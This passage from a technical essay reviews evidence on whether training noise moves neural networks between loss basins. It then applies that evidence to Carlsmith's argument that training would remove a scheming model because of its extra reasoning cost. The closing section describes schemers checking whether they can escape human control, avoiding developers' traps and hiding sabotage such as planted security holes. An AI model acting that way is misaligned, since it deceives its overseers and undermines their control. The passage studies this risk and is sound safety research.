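(Di Carlo and colleagues give twice this value, apparently because they dropped the factor ½.) The network moves as if the valley floor had the height (T/2) ln g(y). If the walls become 1% steeper in each of 1,000 directions, this height rises by about 5T. That changes the odds by a factor of 145, the same factor that small differences in curvature produced under uniform noise.

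With noise proportional to the curvature, the average of x² is η/(2B) everywhere, and the effective height becomes (η/4B) · Tr(H), where Tr(H) is the total curvature. The earlier escape formulas left out the resulting force because they treated the curvature within a valley as constant. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, a difference of about 5 in total curvature cancels a loss gap of 0.001. That difference is small compared with the stability limit at that learning rate, which allows a curvature of 20 in a single direction. In a classifier that fits its data almost perfectly, the noise is weaker, so the force would be too.

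Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in a ResNet variant trained on CIFAR-10. They connected pairs of networks with Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose steeply away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, in one case even though the loss was higher there. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes the force.

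This is good evidence that a level path can be hard to follow, but only for the paths tested. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their search method favors certain kinds of path, and flatter ones may exist. Without the correction every 15 steps, SGD left the path and moved off in other directions. The search could find the path only because it started with both end points, whereas a training run in B has only the local gradient to indicate where A is.

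## Whether training runs cross barriers, and when they stop

Published observations seem to disagree about whether noise carries a training run from basin to basin. Xing, Arpit and colleagues found in *A Walk with SGD* (2018) that SGD almost never crosses a significant barrier, while Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that SGD hops between valleys repeatedly before settling in one. Most of the disagreement arises because the tests can detect different things and cover different parts of training.

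### The loss along a single step

Xing and colleagues trained image classifiers with plain SGD, mostly at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 100. For each step, they computed the full training loss at ten points on the straight line between the old parameters and the new ones. They counted a barrier as crossed if the loss somewhere in between was higher than at both ends. The table gives the number of crossings in one epoch (a pass through the data), which took 450 steps:

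| Network and dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

For VGG-11, the few barriers that appeared late in training were much lower than the loss at the time.

On most steps, the loss instead dipped partway through the step. Xing and colleagues conclude that SGD bounces between the walls of a valley. They call the lowest point along each step the valley floor. The floor fell steadily under full-gradient descent but rose and fell under SGD. They propose that the floor has barriers, and that SGD passes above them because a large learning rate keeps it high on the walls. In the first epoch of VGG-11, the average height above the floor was 0.0625 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 at 0.05. By epoch 100, the heights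 were 0.0025 and 0.0011.

This picture has two problems. The "floor" is the lowest point along only one line through the valley. Noise keeps changing the network's height in the other directions, so the floor would rise and fall even in a single bowl without barriers.

A network whose loss is well above the minimum can still be unlikely to cross a barrier, because only the extra loss in the direction of the barrier helps it cross. Under uniform noise, each direction adds T/2 to the average loss, so with 100 directions and T = 0.001, the average loss is 0.05 above the minimum. A barrier only 0.02 high in a separate direction still has an escape exponent of 0.02/T = 20.

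The count of crossings can also miss real ones. Noise usually takes many steps to carry a network over a barrier, and most of those steps only go uphill or downhill. Only a step that spans the top of the barrier could show a higher loss in the middle, and curvature in sharp directions can hide even that. Suppose the curvature is −1 along the escape route and 20 in a sharp direction. If the sharp direction accounts for only a tenth of the step's squared length, the curvature along the step is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. This is positive, so the loss dips in the middle and the test records no crossing. The test can also record false crossings, because the straight line between two points in the same basin can pass through higher loss.

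Xing and colleagues expected a smaller learning rate to bring SGD down to the barriers on the valley floor and force it to cross them. They saw no crossings, and suggest that SGD found other directions in which the loss could keep falling.

Another of their observations looks more like an escape. Full-gradient descent with added uniform noise got stuck at a high loss. Neither lowering the learning rate nor removing the noise helped, but switching to SGD made the loss fall again. Minibatch noise therefore got the network out of a region where plain gradient descent made no progress, though that region could have been nearly flat rather than a basin with a barrier around it.

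### The comparison with glass

A glass is a liquid that cooled too fast for its molecules to reach their lowest-energy arrangement. The molecules keep rearranging, but more and more slowly. If barriers impeded neural network training, it should slow down in a similar way.

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for it in four image classifiers, which they compared with the p-spin model, a standard mathematical model of a glass. They measured how far the M weights of a network move in a time t, starting from a time t_w:

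Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t)]²

While the loss was falling, the networks moved more slowly the longer they had trained. Physicists call this slowdown ageing, and it also occurs in glasses. The ageing stopped when the training loss came close to zero. After that, the displacement no longer depended on the prior training time t_w, except through changes in the noise strength, and the networks seemed to diffuse along the bottom of the landscape.

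Unlike these networks, the p-spin model stays at a high energy. With as many variables as the networks have weights, it would need an exponentially long time to cross the barriers on the way to the bottom. Baity-Jesi and colleagues infer that the networks reached low loss without crossing large barriers, and that they slowed down because more and more directions became flat. In support of this, a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons slowed down in the same way, although theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers.

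With only ten hidden neurons, the loss instead levelled off well above zero and the displacement curves had a glass-like plateau, which suggests that training got trapped in poor local minima.

This is good evidence that large networks don't need to cross high barriers to reach a low loss. It is much weaker evidence on whether they move between solutions of nearly equal loss, because such moves would hardly affect the loss curve.

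Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, varied the temperature T directly by adding uniform noise to full-gradient descent in networks with 4,830 to 34,522 weights. They measured the time until a tenth of the weights had moved by more than a set distance. If every such movement required crossing a barrier of height ΔL, this time would grow as exp(ΔL/T). Lowering T from ΔL/2 to ΔL/20 would then multiply it by e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

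In networks large enough to fit their data, a tenfold drop in temperature lengthened the time only about tenfold, as in free diffusion. Smaller networks and networks with a penalty on large weights behaved the same way at high temperatures. At low temperatures, their movement no longer depended on the noise and showed ageing. Kerr Winter and Janssen suspect that these networks were trapped in basins. None of the networks showed the plateau that appears in a glass when particles rattle in place before escaping.

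However, the set distance was only 1/300 to 1/6,000 of the typical spread of the weights, and a network can move that far without coming near the edge of its basin. The missing plateau is also hard to interpret. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that basins in neural networks have irregular shapes and no typical size or escape time. If so, escapes need not leave a clear plateau.

### Switching off the noise at many checkpoints

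Yang and colleagues used a test closer to the definition of a basin. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits with SGD, then ran full-gradient descent from each of many saved checkpoints. The end point of each descent should identify the basin that SGD occupied at that checkpoint.

To avoid the problem of reordered neurons, Yang and colleagues compared the sets of test images that the end points got wrong, not their weights. If Eᵢ and Eⱼ are these sets for two end points, their similarity is

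|Eᵢ ∩ Eⱼ| / |Eᵢ ∪ Eⱼ|

For example, if each network misclassifies 200 images and 150 of these are the same, the similarity is 150/250 = 0.6.

Early checkpoints often led to quite different end points, but all checkpoints after a certain time led to similar ones. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time t_f as the earliest checkpoint after which every pair of end points has a similarity above a high threshold. In most settings, the network froze by the time it first classified every training image correctly.

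The flatness of an end point can be measured by the inverse of the geometric mean of its ten largest curvatures. Averaged over 20 runs, the end points became flatter by this measure and their test loss fell as the checkpoints approached the freezing time. After freezing, flatness and test loss changed much less.

To find out how noise affects freezing, they repeated the experiment with learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. The freezing time, measured as ηt_f to allow for the different step lengths, increased with the noise strength η/B. With stronger noise, the final networks were also farther apart and on average flatter. Escape theory also predicts later freezing under stronger noise.

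The experiment is stronger evidence for a change in where the network would end up than for barrier crossing. The different end points may lie in one long connected valley, with SGD drifting along it and each noiseless run stopping at the nearest part of the floor. Similarity would also rise if SGD moved less between late checkpoints, whether or not a barrier confined it.

Comparing two networks' errors can also be a poor way to tell whether they are in the same basin. Frankle and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary image classifiers and found that the number of images they classified differently was about the same whether or not a linear barrier separated them. Searching for low-loss paths between the end points of successive checkpoints would better test whether SGD had crossed a ridge.

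### A valley that splits in two

Yang and colleagues explain freezing with a two-parameter model in which the barrier grows during training. One parameter, y, measures progress, and the other, x, is the position across the valley. At y = 0 there is a single valley. As y increases, the valley splits in two, with a ridge at x = 0 and minima that move out towards x₁ on one side and −x₂ on the other. Both valleys get flatter with time, and the one on the x₁ side is always flatter than the other by a factor γ = (x₁/x₂)².

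The noise is again proportional to the curvature. If S is the noise strength, which increases with η/B, the exponent of the escape time from valley i is

(xᵢ² / 2S) · [y / (y + y_b)]²

where y_b sets how gradually the valley splits. The exponent starts at zero, when moving from one side to the other is easy, and rises towards xᵢ²/(2S). Freezing happens when an escape from the sharper valley takes longer than the landscape takes to change noticeably.

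At any fixed y, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But it also delays freezing until the valleys have moved farther apart, and this effect is larger. In their approximation, the final odds for the flatter valley are

√γ · K^(γ−1)

where K increases with the square root of S. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, quadrupling the noise strength doubles the odds for it.

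The two valleys have equal depth, but adding a loss gap is straightforward. At freezing, the exponent for leaving the sharper valley is about ln K. Suppose that valley A is deeper than valley B by δ, that the barrier measured from B is ΔL, and that γ is now the flatness of A divided by that of B. The exponent for leaving A is then larger than the one for leaving B by a factor of γ(1 + δ/ΔL), so the odds for A are roughly

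K^(γ(1 + δ/ΔL) − 1)

If A and B are equally flat, the odds for A are K^(δ/ΔL), which has the same form as the earlier time-budget bound. If the gap δ is 1% of the barrier ΔL and K is 1,000, the odds are about 1.07 to 1, and A loses this advantage if it is 1% sharper than B.

The relevant values of δ, ΔL and γ are those at the time of freezing. If A's advantage comes from a refinement that develops only in the second half of training, and the network freezes before then, the refinement does not affect which valley the network ends up in.

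### Copies trained from one checkpoint

Frankle and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2019, but kept the minibatch noise. They trained a network for k steps, made copies, and finished training each copy with different minibatches. They called the network stable at step k if there was no linear barrier between the finished copies, which in practice meant that the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between them.

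A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. The larger networks became stable later:

| Network and dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
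| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later have less time to separate, so Frankle and colleagues tested whether this explained the result for the two CIFAR-10 networks. They restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and gave every copy a full-length run, and the results were indistinguishable from those without the restart. Even returning to the high initial learning rate did not send the copies to different regions, which is good evidence that the network was already confined.

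ResNet-20 copies made at step 2,000 still finished more than half as far apart as a network's initial and final weights. Nearly straight low-error lines connected them at every epoch, so they were not separated by a barrier that later disappeared.

The table uses test error, whereas the theory of escape concerns the training loss. On CIFAR-10, training error gave the same result as test error. On ImageNet, the barriers were slightly higher in training error, so by that measure ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint tested.

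These results are more conclusive about the late period than the early one. The late copies had no linear barrier between them, which shows that they ended up in the same basin. A large linear barrier between early copies is weaker evidence of separate basins, since a curved low-loss path may still connect them. The experiment could also miss rare crossings, because it had only nine runs per checkpoint, from three starting points with three minibatch orders each. If each run had a 5% chance of leaving its basin, there would be about a 63% chance that none of the nine did.

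### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a small displacement from that of continuing noise. They copied a network at some point in training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same minibatches in the same order. Any difference between the finished networks therefore came from that one change.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large linear barrier by the end. After only 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps, the same small changes led to much lower barriers. After half of training, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, had any such effect.

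The barriers did not seem to come from the two copies ordering their neurons differently. Matching the copies' neurons did not lower the barriers, and the copies also represented the images differently in their last layers. Better matching methods might still reduce the barriers, but Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely.

When two copies of a network differ in a single weight, they start at almost the same point, and the linear barrier between them is close to zero. The barrier grows during training as the copies move into different basins, but neither copy has to cross a barrier to get there. Theories of escape times therefore don't apply to this kind of divergence.

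The choice of basin can be extremely sensitive and still be biased. The result of a coin toss depends on tiny details of the throw, but a weighted coin still lands on one side more often. Early training could likewise lead to some basins more often than others, even though no one can predict where a particular run will end up.

Training settings changed the sensitivity but did not remove it. Larger batches, slower learning-rate warmup and a wider, shallower network made the outcome more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even the most stable combination, the wide network with slow warmup, had barriers after a change at the start of training.

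### Moves before the barriers have grown

These results help explain the apparent conflict between "hopping" and "no barrier crossing". Early in training, a network can change its destination while its loss keeps falling, because the ridge between the two destinations is still low or does not exist yet. This appears as a move to another valley in a continuation experiment, while a test of the loss along single steps correctly finds no barrier. Later, when there are ridges to cross, the single-step test detects crossings poorly, but the copying experiments show that crossings are at least uncommon.

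The evidence that barriers grow during training is less direct than the evidence for confinement. The linear barriers grow in both copying experiments, but part of that growth is automatic. The error halfway between two networks can't get much worse than random guessing, so the largest possible barrier increases as the two networks improve. No one has tracked the lowest pass between two basins from the start of training to the end.

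Loss falling below a pass also doesn't explain when a network becomes confined. The loss of Draxler and colleagues' ResNet-20 fell below the highest loss on their curved paths only in the last quarter of training, but Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 was confined after 3% of training. The settings differed, but that probably doesn't explain such a large discrepancy. For most of training, the network's loss was probably higher than a pass leading elsewhere, yet the network didn't cross it. This fits the earlier point that extra loss in the wrong directions doesn't help a network cross.

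Any preference for the lower-loss solution would therefore have to act mainly early in training, when the CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified 20% to 25% of test images. At that stage, the eventual difference in loss between two good solutions may be tiny compared with the noise, or may not exist yet.

An experimenter could use the copying method to measure this preference directly, by making several hundred copies of the network shortly before it becomes stable, finishing their training, grouping them by basin and checking whether basins with lower loss contain more copies. The basins compared would need similar curvature to separate the effect of loss from that of flatness. The published experiments have instead measured when copies separate, or how flat the final solutions are.

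### Fine-tuning on a new task

A network confined to one basin on one task may not stay confined when the task changes, because the new training loss has its own basins. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks, again changing one copy slightly. Image classifiers were generally more stable during fine-tuning than when trained from random weights, and more so after longer pre-training.

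The effect of longer pre-training was less predictable in language models. When BERT, an older text model, was fine-tuned from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. In OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, longer pre-training could also make fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable. In both models, earlier and larger changes during fine-tuning led to higher barriers, so the first steps on a new task again had the most influence on where training ended.

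## Large language models: one pass over the data, Adam and a falling learning rate

Most of the experiments on escape and freezing used small image classifiers, trained with SGD on the same images many times. Developers of large language models usually train on most of the text only once. They also use Adam or a related optimizer, put up to millions of tokens in a batch, and lower the learning rate over the run. These differences all affect how often noise can carry a network over a barrier.

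### Fresh data and the golden path

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied whether noise changes where training ends up when every batch is new. They call this online training, as opposed to offline training, which reuses a fixed dataset. They compared different batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, using three networks:

- ResNet-18 on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images
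- ConvNeXt-T, another image classifier, on ImageNet (ten passes with randomly altered images, to imitate fresh data)
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text

In offline training, the noisier runs with small batches eventually reached a lower test loss, but in online training, larger batches gave a lower loss throughout.

This result has two possible explanations. Less noise might lead the network to a different and better region, or noisy runs might follow roughly the same path as noiseless gradient descent, with a somewhat higher loss because of the noise. Vyas and colleagues call the second explanation the golden-path hypothesis.

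To tell them apart, they trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, some steps behind. Switching from 512 to 64 after 960 steps raised the loss, which then followed a shifted copy of the noisy run's curve.

They also compared the models' predicted probabilities, because two models with the same loss can make different predictions. If two models give option i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the total variation distance between them is ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Soon after the switch, the average distance between the switched model and a low-noise model of equal loss was almost the same as between two low-noise models with different random seeds. Without the switch, the distance was larger. The result held for several switching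 times. For ResNet-18, it also held when all runs started from the same weights.

This is good evidence that the amount of noise rarely determines which solution a run reaches in this kind of training, but it does not show that all starting points lead to one solution. If half of all runs ended in solution A and half in solution B, whatever the batch size, two low-noise runs would differ as often as a low-noise run and a switched one, and the test would give the same result. For GPT-2-small, the averages also came from only three pairs of seeds, too few to detect a modest change in the odds of reaching each solution.

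Vyas and colleagues name several cases where the hypothesis fails, including offline training and a problem from Wu and colleagues with two training examples, in which SGD leaves a minimum where gradient descent would stay. The hypothesis also fails for the weights themselves, at least in its simplest form, because two networks can order their neurons differently or have different inactive neurons. Vyas and colleagues prove that noisy runs follow the noiseless path on average when the loss is quadratic, but a quadratic loss has only one basin.

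A small loss gap would be hard to see in such comparisons. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter Llama model, *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing only the initialization seed shifted the smoothed training loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order shifted it by 0.016. Part of the 0.016 may reflect which text each run was seeing at the time. Still, a gap of 0.001 between two solutions is less than a tenth of either shift.

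In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs, but networks with similar learning curves may still lie in different basins.

### Noise and the order of learning

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines deep linear networks, a case in which the effect of noise can be calculated. These networks are chains of matrix multiplications. When the initial weights are small, a network learns the features of its task one after another, and the loss stays on a plateau near a saddle before each new feature.

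For a feature of strength s in a two-layer network, noiseless training changes the learned amount w as

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Starting from w = 0.001, the network learns half of a feature of strength 1 after about 3.5 units of time, and half of a feature of strength 0.5 after about 6.2. With SGD, the features took longer to learn, but the network learned them in the same order. The noise affecting a feature peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it, then fades to zero if the labels contain no random errors. The theory assumes that the layers' weights are balanced and aligned with the features, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results.

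This supports the golden-path hypothesis only on the order of learning. It is not evidence about barriers, because the loss already falls in some direction at each saddle. Deep linear networks trained with squared error and no weight penalty also have no bad local minima for noise to escape from.

The shape of the noise can still rule out some transitions between solutions. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that, in deep linear networks, SGD noise cannot move the weights from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one. Uniform noise can do so with some probability.

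### How Adam changes the escape time

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. Apart from small corrections, it moves the parameter by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, so it takes smaller steps relative to the gradient for parameters with large gradients.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Inertia*, extended the escape theory for curvature-dependent noise to an idealized Adam in which v equals the noise covariance C. If C ≈ H/B, the effective learning rate in a direction with curvature h is η√(B/h). Substituting this for η in the SGD temperature ηh/(2B) gives

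T = (η/2) · √(h/B)

and the exponent of the escape time becomes

(2√B ΔL/η) · [ s/√H_ae + (1 − s)/√|H_be| ]

The symbols mean the same as in the SGD formula, but the exponent here depends on the square roots of the batch size and the curvatures. Adding momentum to SGD doesn't change how its exponent depends on either, and the exponent equals that of plain SGD if the learning rate is adjusted to compensate.

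Adam therefore favors flat basins less strongly. In the earlier example with curvatures of 2 and 10, SGD spent about 50 times as long in the flat basin as in the sharp one. With Adam's learning rate set to 0.017, which gives the flat basin the same exponent of 6, the ratio is about 12. Part of this comes from the factor in front of the exponential, which again contains the Hessian determinants, here raised to the power ¼. Being 1% flatter in each of 1,000 directions multiplies a basin's odds by about 12 under Adam and 145 under uniform noise.

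The earlier limit on how much a small loss gap can change the odds between two basins still applies when the basins have the same curvature. So in this theory, Adam weakens selection by flatness but does not strengthen selection by loss.

Xie and colleagues checked the formula on a test function with known valleys. They made the function sharper by a factor k, using the same rescaling as in their SGD tests. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape time fell roughly as 1/k for SGD with momentum and 1/√k for Adam. But because Adam normalizes the gradient, this rescaling has the same effect on it as multiplying the learning rate η by √k. The Adam result therefore supports an exponent proportional to 1/η but does not test the link between noise and curvature.

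Under the formula, whether Adam or SGD escapes sooner depends on settings such as the batch size. With curvatures of 10 and learning rates of 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, Adam's exponent is about 32 times SGD's at a batch size of 100. The two exponents are equal at a batch size of 100,000, and Adam's is smaller above that.

### Adam and large jumps

In *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020) conclude more firmly that, under heavy-tailed noise, SGD leaves the same basin sooner than Adam. They argue that Adam is slower because its averaging smooths out large gradients, its learning rate is usually lower, and its rescaling removes the uneven structure of the noise.

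The rescaling argument, which compares the volumes of the sets of kicks too small to leave the basin, appears to contain an error. For Adam, this set is the ellipsoid yᵀHy < c, whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), but the argument uses det H. With the correct formula, weak noise in most directions makes the corresponding set larger for SGD, which reverses the comparison.

Their simulation does not settle the matter either. It uses the function min(x², a(x − 1)²), starts at x = 1 and runs 1,000 times for 2,000 steps:

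| a | Distance to the edge of the basin | Barrier height | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 500 | 0.043 | 0.92 | 65.6% |
| 150 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 10.1% |

The lowest barrier was the hardest to cross because its basin was the widest, as the theory of large jumps predicts. Zhou and colleagues report similar behavior for Adam without giving figures, so the simulation doesn't show which optimizer escapes sooner.

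Adam's normalization is a simpler reason to doubt that a single jump can cause an escape. Suppose one gradient g is far larger than the others. At Adam's default settings, it adds 0.1g to m and raises √v to about 0.032g, so the parameter moves by only about 3.2η, however large g is. Over the following steps, the remaining momentum brings the total to about 32η. At the learning rate Vyas and colleagues used for GPT-2-small, 0.0006, the total is about 0.02 per parameter. A jump this size could escape only a narrow basin, unless many parameters jumped together.

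### Larger batches and a falling learning rate

Crossings become rare very quickly as the noise weakens. Suppose that a barrier is just low enough for one expected crossing in 10,000 relaxation times at the peak learning rate, so the exponent is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. By the escape formulas for curvature-dependent noise, the number of crossings per step then falls by the following factors:

| Change | SGD | Adam |
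|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 20% lower | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Learning rate halved | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Batch size doubled | 10,000 | 32 |

The first two rows account for each step covering less time. For a fixed amount of text, doubling the batch size also halves the number of steps, which doubles the factors in the last row.

Developers can offset a larger batch size B by raising the learning rate in proportion to B for SGD, or to √B for Adam, which keeps the exponent the same. Nothing similar offsets a falling learning rate. If noise carries a language model over barriers at all, it should do so almost entirely while the learning rate is near its peak. After that the network should stay in one basin, as in simulated annealing. A schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run leaves more time for crossings than one that lowers it from the start.

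The GPT-2-small runs that support the golden-path hypothesis had a constant learning rate, so they don't test this prediction. The noise did fall when they switched to a larger batch, and their final functions were typical of low-noise runs. If the noisy period had sent many runs to an unusual region and trapped them there, their functions should have stayed different from those of low-noise runs.

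### Barriers between pretrained language models

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured linear barriers between independently trained language models. They first aligned each pair, for example by reordering neurons and rotating internal coordinates. Their method adjusts the rotations in both models to minimize the loss along the line between them. For the Pythia family of language models, the barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, were:

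| Parameters | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it was significantly higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization may matter as well as size.

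Curved paths may have even lower barriers. In small GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* found barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 along straight lines after alignment. Allowing a single bend in the path reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06.

The same paper connected a slightly larger model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, to one trained with Muon. The AdamW model had an evaluation loss of 3.51 and the Muon model 3.48, and the highest loss shown along the path was 3.55. On that path, the climb from the AdamW model was therefore about 0.04, and the loss gap between the two models was 0.03. With a gap this large relative to the barrier, noise could in principle strongly favor the lower-loss model.

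A gap of 0.001 would have much less effect. Under the uniform-noise limit with a million relaxation times, the odds favor the better solution by at most 1.06 to 1 for a barrier of 0.23 and 1.3 to 1 for a barrier of 0.05. The true barriers may be lower, and these measurements used evaluation text instead of the full training loss. The measurements still show that the huge barriers between unaligned models greatly overstate the separation between their functions.

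### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share all their pretraining, so the earlier copying experiments suggest that they might share a basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights lay in one basin, while networks trained from random weights did not.

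Language models are less consistent. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers from the same pretrained model and found that they fell into groups, with significant linear barriers between groups but not within them. The groups also generalized differently to unusual test sentences. One largely ignored word order, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

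So training noise can determine which of two strategies a fine-tuned model uses. This is consistent with the golden-path hypothesis, which concerns fresh data, whereas fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset. The effect doesn't require barrier crossing, as the earlier copies that differed in a single weight showed. A curved low-loss path might still connect the groups, as in other work on linear barriers.

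On some tasks, longer pretraining made fine-tuning of BERT less stable, and the final checkpoint had worse test accuracy than earlier ones despite its lower cross-entropy. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the model had overfitted to its pretraining text and become more sensitive to small changes.

Some later fine-tuned models seem to be linearly connected. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that this is why blends of a model tuned to follow instructions and one tuned for longer reasoning behave well.

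### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Sampling these answers adds another source of noise. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates this noise in models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters by restarting training from the same saved state, with the training problems in the same order. Runs with the same random key reproduced each other, while runs with different keys diverged. Sampling noise can therefore send training along different paths, but the paths could still lie in one basin.

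The main runs used 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. If the optimizer was Adam or something similar, each parameter could typically move by at most about 0.0003 in total. Whether that is enough to leave a basin depends on how many parameters move together and how narrow the basin is.

The noise can also disappear as the model improves. These runs generated eight answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the problem contributes no gradient. When answers are scored only as right or wrong and the model is right 99% of the time, this happens for about 92% of problems. A model that always succeeds gets no gradient from the reward, so it could become trapped much like a network at zero loss, even if another solution had other advantages.

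### The missing ratio

No one appears to have measured the ratio of barrier height to noise, ΔL/T, for large language models, in either pretraining or reinforcement learning. Li and Shen's barriers provide an upper bound on ΔL, but their paper doesn't compare it with the noise. The curvature along the route, the time at which pretraining freezes and the escape time also seem to be unmeasured at this scale.

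A first estimate would not require a new pretraining run. If u is the direction of a low-loss path at some point, the strength of SGD noise along it is

D = (η/2) · uᵀCu

Researchers could estimate D from how much the minibatch gradients vary along u, adjusting for Adam's rescaling. Integrating the slope of the loss divided by D from the start of a path to its highest point would then give an approximate exponent for that path. They could start with the existing paths between GPT-2 models.

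The noise temperature could determine whether a network crosses a barrier during training. For a barrier of 0.05, a temperature of 0.01 gives an exponent of 5 and a wait of about 150 relaxation times, so the network could cross repeatedly during a run. A temperature of 0.001 gives an exponent of 50, and the network would effectively never cross.

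## What this means for the argument that training would remove a costlier schemer

According to the speed-cost argument, training should replace a schemer with an equally capable honest model, because the schemer uses computation for strategy that the honest model can use for the task.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines in detail the argument that training would remove a schemer because of the extra reasoning it has to do. Carlsmith counted this extra reasoning as one reason to worry less about scheming, and estimated a 25% chance that standard methods would produce a schemer when used to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

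### The size of the cost

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to conclude that good performance now will help it gain power later. It also has to check whether it could escape human control yet, even though developers may be setting traps for it. Some schemers would also sabotage their developers' work, for example by putting security holes in code, and have to hide that they had done so. Carlsmith expects the first step to be fairly easy and the checking and sabotage to take more reasoning.

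Carlsmith roughly estimates the computation a schemer needs just to reach its initial conclusion. If a network performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input and this reasoning takes ten, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. A schemer may also need fewer parameters, because many different long-term goals can motivate scheming, including simple ones that take fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith puts this reduction at no more than 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model and judges that the extra computation probably outweighs it. But both effects could be "in the noise" compared with other factors, such as how early developers stop training.

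A 0.1% saving in computation would lower the loss by much less than 0.1%. For example, if the loss scales as computation to the power −0.05, the loss gap δ at a loss of 2 is about 0.0001. In the 124-million-parameter Llama model, changing the initialization seed shifted the loss by about a hundred times that amount.

### Whether training compares the two models

SGD computes a gradient at the network's current parameters, so it measures how small changes to the schemer would affect the loss. The argument tacitly assumes that training also compares the schemer with an honest model elsewhere in parameter space, but SGD never evaluates that model. The honest model's lower loss can affect the outcome only if noise carries the network back and forth between the two, if the loss falls along a path from the schemer to the honest model, or if the advantage already existed when early training determined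 which one the network became.

Carlsmith divides the arguments about scheming along similar lines. Arguments from final properties are based on the reward, speed or simplicity of finished models (reward acts like the loss with its sign reversed). Arguments from the path are based on which models SGD can build through small improvements, and in what order. Carlsmith notes that the path would not matter if SGD could always "find a way" to the model it favors, perhaps because a space with enough dimensions always contains a route to it. Training might then gradually turn a schemer into a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode, the period of activity that training scores.

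Carlsmith treats this as a possibility but does not rely on it. Evolution also works in spaces with many dimensions, yet the order in which it builds things seems to matter a lot. He guesses that the path matters for SGD too, and that a schemer would most likely arise when SGD happens to find a suitable goal early and then gets stuck at a local maximum of the reward.

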